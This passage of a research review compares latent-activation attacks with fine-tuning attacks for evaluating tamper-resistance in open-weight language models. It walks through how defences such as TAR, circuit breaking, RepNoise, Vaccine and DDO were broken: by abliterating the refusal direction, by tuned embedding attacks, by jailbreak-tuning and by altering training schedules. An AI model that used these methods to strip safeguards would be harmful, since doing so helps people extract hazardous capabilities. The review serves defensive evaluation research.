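| Adversarial fine-tuning, up to 10,000 steps | Substantially resistant | Gave way more than ten times sooner |
| Fine-tuning on Wikipedia | No change in hazardous knowledge | Quickly lost its effect |

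An evaluator who ran only the latent attack with multiple-choice questions would prefer circuit breaking with LAT to filtering, but fine-tuning reverses that order by a wide margin. Circuit breaking with LAT comes close to being a false pass, because it lost its effect after fine-tuning on encyclopedia articles unrelated to biological weapons. A company that adapted the model for some ordinary purpose could accidentally remove the safeguard.

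LAT trains a model against latent attacks, so its good result on the latent test is not surprising. But training perturbed six layers and the test perturbed five, with only one layer in common. The protection therefore extended to perturbations at layers that training had not covered, though not to changes in the weights.

With cloze questions, which give the model no options to guess from, filtering is the stronger defence in both the latent test and the fine-tuning test. On this evidence, whether the proxy ranks these two defences correctly depends on the question format. Most of Che and colleagues' results come from multiple-choice questions, so their latent results could be similarly distorted.

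Combining the defences gives a second case in which the two tests diverge. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it more resistant to latent attacks. Its resistance to fine-tuning improved slightly at best. A developer who used latent attacks to measure the value of the extra training would conclude that it had made the open-weight model considerably safer against tampering, when the benefit against fine-tuning was small or nil. (The combination was also better at resisting prompts that contain worked examples, so it might still be worth having.)

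### What 10,000 steps can and cannot establish

The fine-tuning result for filtered models is impressive compared with defences added after pretraining, which usually fail within a few hundred steps. It still needs careful interpretation, because O'Brien and colleagues report the average of four adversarial attacks on each model, two with LoRA and two with all the weights, whereas an attacker would keep the best of the four. They also acknowledge that stronger attacks probably exist.

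Running 10,000 steps also doesn't take much effort. The attacks took about 17 hours on two high-end GPUs, and anyone able to run 100 steps already has the hardware and code to run thousands more at little extra cost. O'Brien and colleagues think data may be the real obstacle. WMDP's developers reported spending over $200,000 on its datasets and questions, and truly dangerous text might be even harder for an attacker to collect than a harmless stand-in. This is plausible, but nobody has measured how good the text must be for an attack to work. An attacker could also use the published WMDP documents as a first stage, as this experiment did.

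Filtered models can serve as a control for fine-tuning attacks as well as latent ones. If models that lack the knowledge learn it slowly over 305 million tokens, new learning can't explain the jump of more than 25 points that Che and colleagues got from about 33,000 tokens. The filtered models' fine-tuning text was about 9,000 times as long and directly about the hazardous subject. The comparison isn't exact, because Llama-3-8B-Instruct is more capable than the filtered models and may learn faster from a given text, but it would have to learn enormously faster to change the conclusion.

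Fine-tuning tests also have a problem with shortcuts. In another experiment, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite the hazardous documents so that they were false, then mixed them into the final phase of training. They hoped that learning wrong facts would make the right ones harder to learn. The models learned slightly more slowly under attack, but training on the false documents often raised their scores on hazardous biology. Since the documents were supposed to contain no correct facts, O'Brien and colleagues suspect that exposure to biology-like text helped the models exploit patterns in the questions. If so, some of the gain from fine-tuning on biology papers may also come from such shortcuts, and an evaluator can't treat the fine-tuning result as a perfect measure of knowledge against which to judge the latent result.

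### When the information is in the prompt

Filtered models failed a much simpler test that involves no tampering. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write a multiple-choice question from each of 1,000 biology paper abstracts. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models did poorly without the abstracts and well with them, because they had never learned the facts but could still read them in the abstracts.

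A filtered model with circuit breaking was mostly unable to use hazardous biology in its prompt, because circuit breaking disrupts how the model processes such text wherever it comes from. But when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models before supplying the abstracts, every defence failed, including the combination of filtering and circuit breaking.

This means that a filtered model can do well under both a latent attack and a fine-tuning attack and still be able to work with dangerous material that somebody gives it. The model adds less risk when the material is easy to find with a search engine, because the user could read it directly. The more worrying case is a user who has obtained specialised documents and needs help to understand them. Neither tampering test measures that risk when it is run separately with closed-book questions. Every model also failed under the combined attack,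 so an evaluator can't assume from separate tests that the defences cover each other's weaknesses.

### Does absence make the tests agree?

Latent attacks and fine-tuning should agree best when the knowledge is truly gone, because a perturbation then has nothing to bring out and a short fine-tuning run has nothing to revive. Results from the filtered models support this on cloze questions but not on multiple-choice questions, where latent attacks still raised scores. Agreement therefore depends on using a test that measures knowledge rather than skill at guessing.

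The agreement also has a limit, because fine-tuning on enough good text would eventually teach a filtered model what it never learned. The result of a latent attack doesn't depend on how much text the attacker has. So when both tests fail on a filtered model, they agree only up to some amount of training. That amount was at least 305 million tokens in these experiments, but a latent attack could not have revealed the figure.

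Unlearned models are difficult to evaluate when they score near chance on hazardous questions but retain most of the knowledge in their weights. Seven of the eight methods Che and colleagues tested produced such models, and fine-tuning revealed the knowledge in all of them. If a latent attack on such a model succeeds on a cloze test but fails on a filtered control, the evaluator has good reason to expect fine-tuning to succeed too. If the attack fails on the unlearned model, a single step of fine-tuning would be a better test of whether the knowledge is gone.

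Filtering may not provide such a reference point for refusal. O'Brien and colleagues also examined models that another team had trained on data with toxic and other harmful text removed, and found that they were not consistently harder to fine-tune into misbehaving than unfiltered models. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which a model can learn only from a small set of documents, but not for general tendencies such as willingness to comply, which it can learn from almost any text.

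## Refusal safeguards: do latent attacks and fine-tuning agree?

Refusal training leaves a model's harmful knowledge in its weights, so latent attacks and fine-tuning attacks both only have to make the model use it. Latent attacks should therefore be a better proxy for fine-tuning attacks on refusal than on unlearning, but the results are mixed. Four defences that act on a model's activations did almost nothing to keep it refusing after malicious tampering. Some defences built to resist fine-tuning failed when researchers removed the model's refusal direction, which takes no training. Results from the two kinds of attack agreed better on models that had not been trained against the latent test, but the evidence for this comes from only five models.

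### Nine attacks on 21 models

Hossain and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, on models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Eight of their nine attacks fine-tune the model. Two of these use ordinary book text, to imitate a developer who weakens a safeguard by accident. Three use harmful requests with compliant answers; one trains all the weights, one trains a LoRA correction, and one trains the model's behaviour in French. The other three are versions of jailbreak-tuning, which adds the same jailbreak-like framing to every harmful example. The ninth attack changes embeddings and is the only one that doesn't change the weights.

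Each fine-tuning attack was represented by the most harmful of 40 configurations that lowered the model's MMLU-Pro score by no more than 10%. Every model was vulnerable to at least one attack, with a worst-case StrongREJECT score above 0.74. A model that refused nothing and earned 4 out of 5 for both specificity and convincingness on every answer would score about that. Jailbreak-tuning was usually the most damaging attack.

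The exact order of the models depends partly on how harmful compliance is measured. Across 48 combinations of model and attack, changes in the StrongREJECT score had rank correlations of 0.71, 0.66 and 0.54 with changes in three other measures. If two reasonable measures of the same fine-tuned models agree only this well, we can't expect a latent test to match either of them perfectly.

Some of the differences in score between models also reflect capability rather than safeguards. After malicious attacks, Qwen3-0.6B-Base scored 0.76 on average and Qwen3-8B-Base scored 0.84, although they refused about equally often (12% and 10%). The smaller model's answers were less specific and less convincing. An evaluator who correlated latent-attack results with these scores would therefore be partly predicting each model's capability.

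### Four defences that act on activations

Five of the 21 models are versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a published defence. One, TAR, trains against simulated fine-tuning. The other four defences work on activations. Among them, LAT trains the model against optimised perturbations, and ReFAT trains it to refuse without the refusal feature. *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training* (Yu, Do and colleagues, 2025) argues that removing this feature comes close to the worst perturbation an attacker could apply. If so, a model that can refuse without the feature should withstand many other attacks too.

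Circuit breaking, also called RR, uses a loss with two terms:

α‖h_b − h′_b‖² + β max(0, cos(h_h, h′_h))

The first term keeps the activations for benign text, h′_b, close to those of the original model, h_b. The second turns the activations for harmful text, h′_h, until they are at least at right angles to the original ones, h_h. Later layers then tend to produce incoherent text. The fourth defence, CRL (contrastive representation learning), comes from Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*. For each harmful text, it adds the loss

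max(0, d(h′, p) − d(h′, h) + m)

where h′ is the new activation, h is the original model's activation, p is the average new activation for harmful texts, d is a distance and m is a margin. The loss reaches zero once h′ is closer to p than to h by at least m. This gathers harmful texts into one region, away from where the original model represented them. A similar term keeps benign activations apart from that region. CRL also trains against an adversary that perturbs a randomly chosen layer, so it includes a form of latent adversarial training.

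All four defenses have done well against at least one attack on activations. Simko and colleagues report that CRL cut the success rate of embedding attacks on Llama 3 8B from 29% to 5%. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) found that circuit breaking, LAT and ReFAT preserved refusals when the refusal direction was removed from the activations. The same attack made an undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct comply with 85% of harmful requests.

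That protection mostly did not carry over to Hossain and colleagues' attacks. Averaged over the malicious attacks, the undefended model refused about 10% of harmful requests, and the four models with activation-based defences refused between about 9% and 13%. The ReFAT result is evidence against the idea that fine-tuning breaks refusals mainly by suppressing one feature, because the ReFAT model had learned to refuse without that feature and lost its refusals anyway.

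Refusal rates alone could understate the protection from circuit breaking and CRL, which can work by garbling a model's harmful answers. The StrongREJECT score accounts for this because it is low for vague or incoherent text. When Hossain and colleagues used the small scoring model, CRL averaged 0.70 and the undefended model 0.76, a small benefit. The worst-case score exceeded 0.74 for all five defended models.

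TAR was the exception on average. It refused 38% of harmful requests after malicious tampering, and its average score was 0.41. But the TAR model was much less capable even before the attack, scoring 18% on MMLU-Pro compared with at least 40% for the other defended models. Its score was low partly because it didn't follow the requested answer format, but a judge that ignored the format still gave it only 24%. The 10% limit on lost utility doesn't capture this damage, since it compares each attacked model with the same model before the attack.

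Poorer answers probably account for some of TAR's apparent resistance. If TAR differed from the undefended model only in refusing more often, its average score would be about 0.76 × 0.62 / 0.90, or 0.52, where 0.62 and 0.90 are the shares of requests that TAR and the undefended model, respectively, did not refuse. This suggests that refusals explain about two-thirds of the reduction, though the estimate is rough because the refusal rates come from the rubric and the averages from the small scoring model.

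### How the search changes the verdict

Fine-tuning broke the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models that the embedding attack had harmed comparatively little, so this version of the latent test understated their vulnerability to fine-tuning. But Hossain and colleagues had not tuned the embedding attack, and results for circuit breaking show that tuning an attack can make a large difference.

In the original evaluation of circuit breaking, embedding attacks succeeded 15.7% of the time on the circuit-broken Mistral model and 9.6% on the circuit-broken Llama-3-8B-Instruct model. Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, reached 100% on both by making simple changes to the attack and sampling several responses each time. They found the original attack very sensitive to one search setting and note that the weakness is not unique to circuit breaking.

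The original 9.6% would have been a false pass, since fine-tuning later removed nearly all of the defended model's refusals. The revised attack correctly shows that the same defence can be broken. So the original latent test disagreed with fine-tuning largely because its search was poor, which an evaluator can fix, and not because of a limit on what changes to activations can do. However, if the revised attack succeeds on 100% of requests for every model, it shows that all of them can be broken but not which is harder to break.

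Hossain and colleagues used a configuration that Schwinn and Geisler had found effective, so the embedding attack's mild results are not due to an obviously poor choice. That configuration might still suit circuit-breaking models better than others. A graded score is also harder to raise than a success rate that counts an attack as successful if any one of several responses is harmful. A fair comparison would tune the embedding attack separately for each model and score it the same way as fine-tuning. Without that comparison, the results are weak evidence that embedding attacks are inherently milder than fine-tuning.

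The same thing happened with attacks on the refusal direction. The best of the trained defences stopped almost all standard attacks, but when Muhamed and colleagues adapted the attack to the defended model, it succeeded on 58% of requests, still without any training.

### When fine-tuning breaks nearly every model

Even with a well-tuned latent attack, these 21 models would be a poor test of whether latent attacks and fine-tuning rank models similarly. Measuring a correlation requires both sets of scores to vary. If fine-tuning breaks nearly every model, the fine-tuning scores bunch near the top of the scale and leave little variation for a latent test to predict, a problem known as restriction of range.

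The effect is easy to work out in an invented example. Suppose that the true fine-tuning scores of a varied set of models have a standard deviation of 0.20, and that chance adds an error with a standard deviation of 0.05 to each measurement. The true differences then make up

0.20² / (0.20² + 0.05²) = 94%

of the variance in the measured scores. A latent test that tracked the true scores perfectly would have an expected correlation of about √0.94, or 0.97, with the measured ones. Now suppose that nearly every model breaks, so the true scores have a standard deviation of only 0.04. The error is the same size as before, but the true differences make up only 39% of the variance, and the same perfect test would reach a correlation of only about 0.62. A real latent test, with errors of its own, would do worse.

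A low correlation among thoroughly broken models would therefore be weak evidence against the proxy, and a high one would be weak evidence for it if it depended on a single unusual model. Suppose four defences all have a fine-tuning resistance of 0 and a fifth, like TAR, has a resistance of 1. If a latent test gives the first four resistance scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the fifth a score of 5, the correlation is 0.71, even though the test has only picked out the fifth defence. The differences it found among the other four don't match any differences in their fine-tuning resistance. If the test had scored the fifth defence 1 and the others 2, 3, 4 and 5, the correlation would have been −0.71.

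Restriction of range affects only the claim about ranking. A single model that withstands the latent test and then fails under fine-tuning is enough to show a false pass, so the results for ReFAT, LAT and CRL are informative even though a correlation across all 21 models would not be.

### Weakening the attack to separate the models

One way to restore some variation is to use a weaker fine-tuning attack, which breaks some models and not others. Hossain and colleagues did this with defences that they trained themselves. One was Booster, which tries to make the first step of harmful fine-tuning unproductive. If ℓ(θ) is the model's loss on harmful answers, g is the direction in which that loss rises fastest and α is the size of a step, Booster adds the penalty

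λ × [ℓ(θ) − ℓ(θ − αg)]

to the training loss. If one harmful step would lower the loss from 3.0 to 2.6, the penalty is 0.4λ, and training adjusts the weights to bring it down.

After a weakened attack, Booster lowered Qwen3-8B's StrongREJECT score from 0.56 to 0.07. Under the strong attack, scores stayed at 0.82 or above. Booster therefore looks like an almost complete defence in the weakened test, even though a determined attacker would still succeed. The 0.07 also overstates Booster's protection because Hossain and colleagues tried 30 versions of Booster and selected for a low score after the weakened attack. They had chosen that attack's configuration on the undefended model and did not readjust it to Booster during this search.

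CRL's advantage also shrank as the attacks grew stronger. In an earlier version of the benchmark, the attacks used about 64 to 100 harmful examples, and CRL lowered the average score after malicious attacks by 0.25 compared with the undefended model. In the final version, with 1,350 harmful examples, the difference was 0.06 on the small scoring model. The extra data may not explain the whole change, because other parts of the benchmark changed too. It seems to explain at least part of it, since in a separate check on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, raising the number of harmful examples from 64 to 3,000 increased the best scores from about 0.63 to 0.70.

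Researchers can study the ranking claim with a weakened attack because its results differ between defences. But a latent test that predicted those differences would be a proxy only for the weakened attack. Booster's large advantage under that attack mostly disappeared at full strength, so an accurate prediction would have favoured a defence that offers little protection from a capable attacker.

### Fine-tuning defences under changes that need no training

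Defences against fine-tuning often rest on the assumption that an attacker must train the model to get harmful behaviour from it. This need not be true, because a refusal-trained model already has the knowledge. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested two such defences with prefilled answers and with abliteration, a weight edit that removes the model's refusal direction. Neither attack needs gradients or harmful training examples.

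SEAM, one of the two defences, is meant to make harmful fine-tuning self-destructive. During training, it compares the gradient for harmful answers with the gradient for ordinary ones and pushes them in opposite directions. A fine-tuning step that makes the model better at harmful answers should then make it worse at everything else. Abliteration involves no such steps, so it can remove the refusals without triggering this damage.

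In the main experiments, on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the SEAM model gave harmful answers to between 0% and 2% of requests on three benchmarks before abliteration, and to between 73% and 96% afterward. One version of abliteration left the model's general ability almost intact, lowering its MMLU score from 63.0% to 61.5%. Prefilling alone raised the rates of harmful answers by at most 9 percentage points.

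TAR held up better. On the BeaverTails benchmark, abliteration raised its rate of harmful answers from 5% to 26%, compared with a rise from 13% to 85% for the undefended model. Kuo and colleagues counted a request as a success if any of 96 edited versions of the model gave a harmful answer. When they used only one version, chosen for its results on other requests, the rate was 58% for SEAM but 6% for TAR, close to TAR's 5% without an attack. Much of the apparent effect on TAR may therefore come from having 96 tries. TAR's figures are less reliable on the HarmBench benchmark, where the paper gives both 33% and 77% as the result of the full search. TAR again made the model less capable even before any attack, with an MMLU score of 47.4%, compared with 68.0% for the undefended model.

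A 2026 workshop paper, *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, reached a similar conclusion with three other models: Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with a self-destructive safeguard, a 1.7-billion-parameter model that its developers had made safer during pretraining, and Qwen3.5-9B. Manipulating the prompts and the start of the answers substantially increased harmful responses, as did removing the refusal direction. The models are fairly small, but one of them extends the result to a safeguard built in during pretraining.

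A model that passes a fine-tuning test can therefore still fail a latent-attack test. Latent attacks are a threat in their own right, so they are worth testing for whether or not they predict fine-tuning results. Anyone who can fine-tune an open-weight model can also alter its activations, and will probably use whichever method works.

### Both attacks on the same models

Kuo and colleagues also ran fine-tuning and abliteration on the same set of defended versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so the two attacks can be compared directly. They included their own defence, ART (abliteration-resistant tuning), which simulates abliteration during training and then adjusts the model so that harmful answers remain unlikely after abliteration. The table gives the percentage of BeaverTails requests on which each attack succeeded.

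| Model | Fine-tuning | Abliteration |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 76.6 | 99 |
| RepNoise | 75.8 | 87 |
| SEAM | 73.4 | 98 |
| Vaccine | 56.8 | 79 |
| TAR | 50.4 | 83 |
| ART | 76.8 | 65 |
| SEAM + ART | 73.6 | 78 |
| TAR + ART | 43.0 | 67 |

Across the five models without ART, the two attacks have a rank correlation of 0.8. This is the most encouraging result for the proxy on refusal safeguards, but with so few models, unrelated attacks would produce a correlation at least that high about one time in 15. The undefended model also raises the correlation because it comes out worst on both attacks. Without it, the correlation is 0.6.

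Adding the three models with ART lowers the correlation to 0.12. ART alone cut the success rate of abliteration by 34 points but left fine-tuning about as effective as before. Because ART trains against abliteration, abliteration now measures how well that training worked rather than how robust the model's refusals are in general. A proxy that ranks ordinary defences fairly well can therefore stop working as soon as developers train against it, and they have a strong incentive to do so once evaluators rely on it.

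If a latent test is conservative, abliteration should do at least as much damage as fine-tuning. In the same figures, it did so on seven of the eight models, with ART again the only exception. This looks better than the embedding attack's record, but the comparison with fine-tuning probably favours abliteration. In their main experiments, Kuo and colleagues gave abliteration many tries per request, and nothing suggests that they tuned the fine-tuning attack as thoroughly as Hossain and colleagues did. A stronger fine-tuning attack could easily produce more exceptions.

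Vaccine is the best evidence that training against perturbed activations can help against fine-tuning. It lowered the success rate of fine-tuning by about 20 points, much more than RepNoise or SEAM did. However, this kind of training may make models much less useful. When Hossain and colleagues applied T-Vaccine, a variant that perturbs only selected layers, to Llama 3 8B models, MMLU-Pro scores fell from about 40% to 8%. They suggest that T-Vaccine's developers may not have designed it to keep a model useful before further fine-tuning.

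TAR's results vary so much between experiments that it is risky to treat a defence's robustness as fixed. Abliteration succeeded on 83% of requests against the TAR model in this comparison but on 26% in the main experiments, which used the same base model and benchmark. Hossain and colleagues retrained TAR and got an average StrongREJECT score of 0.717 across five fine-tuning attacks, barely below the undefended model's 0.760. The released TAR model had looked far more resistant in their benchmark. Evaluators should therefore test the model they intend to release, since good results for another model with the same defence may not apply to it.

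### A defence aimed at the test

Training against a latent attack is not the only way to pass one. The defence proposed by Muhamed and colleagues, called DDO, misleads the attacker about which direction to remove. Standard abliteration estimates the refusal direction as the difference between two averages:

d = mean activation for harmful prompts − mean activation for harmless prompts

DDO rewires a few little-used neurons so that harmful prompts also produce a large signal at right angles to the true refusal direction. If this decoy is ten times as large as the refusal part of the difference, the cosine between the attacker's estimate and the true direction is 1/√(1 + 10²), or about 0.1. The attacker then mostly removes the decoy, and the model keeps refusing.

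On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, DDO reduced the success rate of the standard attack from 85% to 1.8% and of an automated weight-editing tool from 88.7% to 18%. An attack adapted to the defence still succeeded 65% of the time. Muhamed and colleagues left fine-tuning outside their threat model, so they did not measure how DDO affects it.

DDO may well be useful against people who apply ready-made tools to remove refusals, which is its stated purpose. But its results are a reason for caution about using latent attacks to predict resistance to fine-tuning. DDO leaves most of the original weights unchanged and interferes with a particular way of estimating the refusal direction. Gradient-based training doesn't need that estimate, so there is no obvious reason to expect DDO to slow it down. The 1.8% is therefore little evidence of strong resistance to fine-tuning. A latent attack that searches for a perturbation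 by gradient descent would be a better check, because the decoy does not directly interfere with that search.

### Which defences resist which attacks

The table below covers the models that Kuo and colleagues tested with both fine-tuning and abliteration. A defence counts as resistant to an attack if it lowered the attack's success rate by at least 25 percentage points. Any cut-off would be somewhat arbitrary, and this one is lenient. TAR with ART meets it for both attacks, even though fine-tuning still succeeded on 43% of requests and abliteration on 67%. Vaccine falls just short on both.

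The other placements in the table combine tests by different researchers. ReFAT, LAT and CRL withstood at least one attack on activations, but after malicious tampering they refused about as rarely as the undefended model. Circuit breaking appears twice because it withstood the standard removal of the refusal direction but not the improved embedding attack. Removing the refusal direction counts as a latent attack here, even when researchers did this by editing the weights. DDO is not in the table because it has no fine-tuning result.

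| | Resists fine-tuning | Does not resist fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Resists latent attacks | TAR + ART | ReFAT, LAT, CRL, ART, circuit breaking (standard removal of the refusal direction) |
| Does not resist latent attacks | TAR | SEAM, SEAM + ART, RepNoise, Vaccine, circuit breaking (improved embedding attack) |

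## Short and bounded tests against longer fine-tuning

Evaluators set limits in advance on latent attacks, small weight perturbations and short fine-tuning runs, but someone who has downloaded a model can keep training it for as long as they like. The limited tests take a fraction of the compute, but most of the evidence suggests that resistance to them doesn't predict resistance to longer training. Zloczower and colleagues found that harmfulness ended above its starting level in all 72 of their fine-tuning runs on defended models. Half of those runs involved defences that train a model to withstand bounded perturbations of its activations or weights.

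### How TAR simulates an attacker

The best-known attempt to protect a model against long attacks by training it against short ones is TAR (tampering attack resistance). Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, reported that it withstood up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. The method starts with unlearning similar to RMU and then runs a loop. The program fine-tunes a copy of the model on hazardous text for 64 steps, measures how well the attacked copy predicts such text, and adjusts the original model so that the next attack will achieve less. The objective is

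minimise over θ: λ₁ × average of L_TR(attack(θ)) + λ₂ × L_retain(θ)

Here attack(θ) is the model after a simulated attack, and the average is over several kinds of attack. L_TR is low when the attacked model's predictions for the next word of hazardous text are as uncertain as possible. L_retain keeps the model's predictions and activations on ordinary text close to what they were. Calculating exactly how a change in θ would alter the result of 64 training steps is impractical, so TAR calculates the gradient at the attacked weights and applies it to the original ones, as if the attack moved the weights by the same amount regardless of θ.

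The choice of tamper-resistance loss, L_TR, mattered a great deal. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried to maximise the attacker's training loss, the model learned to make that loss spike in the first few steps, but it was low again by the later ones. When they rewarded uncertainty instead, the model eventually kept the attacker from making progress at any of the 64 steps.

"Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs" tested TAR, which trains a model against 64-step attacks, on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 28 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 1,000 steps long. Accuracy on WMDP-Bio averaged 31.3% afterwards, compared with 57.7% for RMU and 70.5% for the undefended model. In one 1,000-step attack, the attacker's loss stopped falling after about 200 steps and stayed high until the end. So training against short attacks can protect a model against a much longer attack of a similar kind. But two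 attacks that used parameter-efficient fine-tuning, the family that includes LoRA, broke the safeguard. TAR also reduced accuracy on unrelated MMLU subjects from 67.3% to 54.9%.

In the conference version of the paper, which kept the same title, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025) claimed resistance to hundreds of fine-tuning steps instead of thousands. They now used 26 attacks, usually of 500 steps, with three random seeds each. WMDP-Bio accuracy averaged 35.2% after the attacks, but four attacks raised it to at least 60%, and the most effective raised it to 68%.

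### Repeating the attacks on TAR and RepNoise

Between those two versions, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) found in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that TAR's resistance depended heavily on the details of the attack. They repeated three of the original attacks on a released TAR model, using the original code and running each attack five times with different random seeds. TAR's developers had reported that two of the three attacks failed completely and the other reached about 45%, but in the new tests the best run of each exceeded 60%. The reported figures were within the range of the new results, so the original experiments were probably accurate but had too few repetitions to find the worst case.

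The noise-based defence RepNoise had a similar problem. Its developers had reported that it still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 examples, but their code always presented those examples in the same order. When Qi and colleagues shuffled them, the worst of five runs left the model almost as harmful as the undefended Llama-2-7B-Chat at two of the three learning rates. Replacing the custom training code with a widely used library made the attacks on both defences more consistent.

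The TAR model's loss curves suggest why it was so sensitive. In the attacks it resisted best, the gradients were very large in the first few steps and the loss spiked. Qi and colleagues suspect that these updates damaged the model so badly that it could no longer answer the questions. A learning-rate schedule with a gentler start largely removed the spike and recovered most of the lost accuracy every time. TAR therefore seems to have relied on early instability, the same weakness its developers had noticed in the alternative loss.

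The result also depended on the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning the TAR model on biology text it was supposed to remember largely restored its accuracy on hazardous questions. The RepNoise model recovered much of its ability to answer harmful questions after training on 100 harmless examples. Neither dataset was meant to contain the removed material, so most of it must still have been in the weights.

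An earlier TAR model's score on WMDP-Bio rose without any tampering when Qi and colleagues changed the test format. The model scored about 25% in the standard format, which compares the probabilities of the four answer letters, but more than 45% when they put the questions in Llama-3's usual chat format and took the answer from the full response. The later model didn't have this weakness, but it had become oversensitive to harmless biology questions.

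All of these fine-tuning attacks took well under the 5,000 steps that TAR had supposedly withstood. The number of steps a model survives therefore depends on the attack as well as the model. Qi and colleagues compare this with the ratings given to safes. A TL-15 rating means that a safe withstood an expert using a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes, and it does not cover other tools. A similar claim about a model would have to state the data, training methods and number of repetitions as well as the number of steps.

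### Four templates of defence

TAR and RepNoise are two of 15 defences that Zloczower and colleagues reviewed, 12 of them published since 2025. They sort the defences by what each is meant to do to an attacker. "Anchoring" defences try to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour, while "self-destruction" defences let it learn but try to ruin its general ability in the process. They also found that the training losses fit four templates:

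| Template | Training loss | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Robust basin | max over δ in Δ of L_align(θ + δ) + λL_c(θ) | Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning |
| Information removal | L_align(θ) − βL_h(θ) + αR_purge(θ) | RepNoise |
| Look-ahead | L_align(θ) + λR(θ′) | TAR, Booster, CTRAP |
| Coupling trap | L_align(θ) + L_couple(θ) | SEAM, SDD |

L_align is low when the model refuses harmful requests and answers ordinary ones well, and L_c covers only the ordinary ones. In a robust basin, δ is a perturbation and Δ is the set of perturbations the developer allows, such as all those up to a certain length. Training looks for the δ in Δ that damages the model most, then adjusts the weights to reduce the damage.

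Information-removal defences raise L_h, the loss on harmful answers, and add a term that scrambles the activations for harmful text. Look-ahead defences simulate an attack that turns θ into θ′, then add a penalty based on θ′. TAR penalises an attacked model that has learned the hazardous material, while CTRAP penalises one that can still hold an ordinary conversation. Coupling traps link harmful learning to a loss of ability without simulating an attack. For example, SDD trains the model to answer harmful requests with fluent but irrelevant text, and is intended to make undoing this training also damage the model's ability to follow instructions.

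Zloczower and colleagues apply their objection to Vaccine to all four templates: an attacker can train past whatever region or number of steps the developer planned for. This is a good reason to expect longer fine-tuning to undo these defences, but it isn't proof. A model might stay safe well outside the region it trained in, or leaving that region might take more training than an attacker can manage. The argument is also weaker for information removal, because the region matters less if the information is gone. Zloczower and colleagues didn't test a defence of that kind, although the results of Qi and colleagues suggest that RepNoise, at least, leaves the information in place.

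### Training against a bounded perturbation

The robust-basin defences are the most relevant to proxy testing because they make models resistant to the kind of perturbation that a proxy test applies. If that resistance carried over to fine-tuning, models with these defences should withstand long attacks better than models with other defences.

Vaccine perturbs activations. Huang, Hu and Liu (2024), in *Vaccine*, began by fine-tuning a safety-trained model on data that was partly harmful and measuring how far its activations moved. The movement, which they call harmful embedding drift, grew with the share of harmful data, as did the model's harmfulness. They conjecture that the drift is what breaks the safeguard. Vaccine therefore adds a perturbation to the activations of every layer during safety training. For layer l it is

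ε_l = ρ × g_l / ‖g‖

where g_l is the gradient of the loss with respect to that layer's activations, g joins the gradients of all the layers, and ρ is the total length allowed. Each training step runs the model forwards and backwards once to find the perturbation, then again with the perturbation in place to update the weights.

This simulated adversary is weak because it takes a single gradient step and all the layers share one limit, ρ. If the gradients in a 32-layer model were equally long, each layer would move by only ρ/√32, or about 0.18ρ. Huang and colleagues also designed Vaccine for a milder threat, a customer who uploads some harmful examples among ordinary ones to a fine-tuning service. In that setting, Vaccine lowered the harmfulness score by up to 9.8% compared with standard safety training.

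VAA and SAM-unlearning perturb the weights, which is closer to what fine-tuning does. VAA first runs a trial attack to find which safety examples the model forgets. It then perturbs the weights during safety training and trains more on whichever group of examples the model handles worse. SAM-unlearning combines negative preference optimisation (NPO), an unlearning method, with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which moves the weights a short way in the most damaging direction and trains the model to keep its safeguard there.

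### Seventy-two longer attacks

Zloczower and colleagues tested these three defences along with Booster, CTRAP and SDD. They applied each defence to Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Zephyr-7B-β, then attacked every defended model at three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs. They attacked the undefended models the same way for comparison. Each attack used LoRA to train the model for three epochs (3,375 steps) on 9,000 harmful requests with compliant answers.

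Each run produced 21 checkpoints, close together at the start and further apart later. At each checkpoint, harmfulness was measured as the average StrongREJECT score on 1,000 new requests, and capability as the average accuracy on 600 questions from four general tests. The attack was deliberately simple, using the same data and objective throughout and not trying to exploit the weaknesses of a particular defence.

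Harmfulness rose between release and the end of training in all 72 runs, by an average of 0.372 (range 0.022 to 0.520). In most runs, the rise came during the first pass through the data, after about as much training as in the undefended model. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models ended between 0.515 and 0.527 and the undefended one at 0.528, so the defences made almost no difference after three passes.

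Vaccine on Llama-2 is the clearest case in which protection against perturbed activations did not last. At the highest learning rate, the attacker's model scored 0.393 on harmfulness and 0.537 on capability, compared with 0.013 and 0.451 for the model the developer would have released. On Llama-3.1, Vaccine had lowered the success rate of Kuo and colleagues' fine-tuning attack by about 20 percentage points, but it gave no meaningful protection by the end of this longer attack. The two studies used different measures, so the attack's length may not explain the whole difference.

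The exceptions involve models that were less capable before the attack or lost capability during it. VAA kept Zephyr's harmfulness at or below 0.069 throughout the attack at all three learning rates. But the defended model's capability was only 0.425 before the attack, compared with 0.664 for the undefended Zephyr. It fell to 0.378 at the highest learning rate. Some of the model's low harmfulness may therefore reflect poor answers. Zloczower and colleagues also point out that a longer attack might still have broken the defense.

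VAA did worse on Qwen3. At the highest learning rate, the model's harmfulness reached 0.363 before falling to 0.241, and its capability fell from 0.455 to 0.255, about the level of guessing. The final model would be of little use to an attacker, but an earlier checkpoint might have been more useful. CTRAP is designed to make harmful training destroy a model's abilities, but on Zephyr the damage was modest. Capability fell from 0.574 to 0.501, while harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521.

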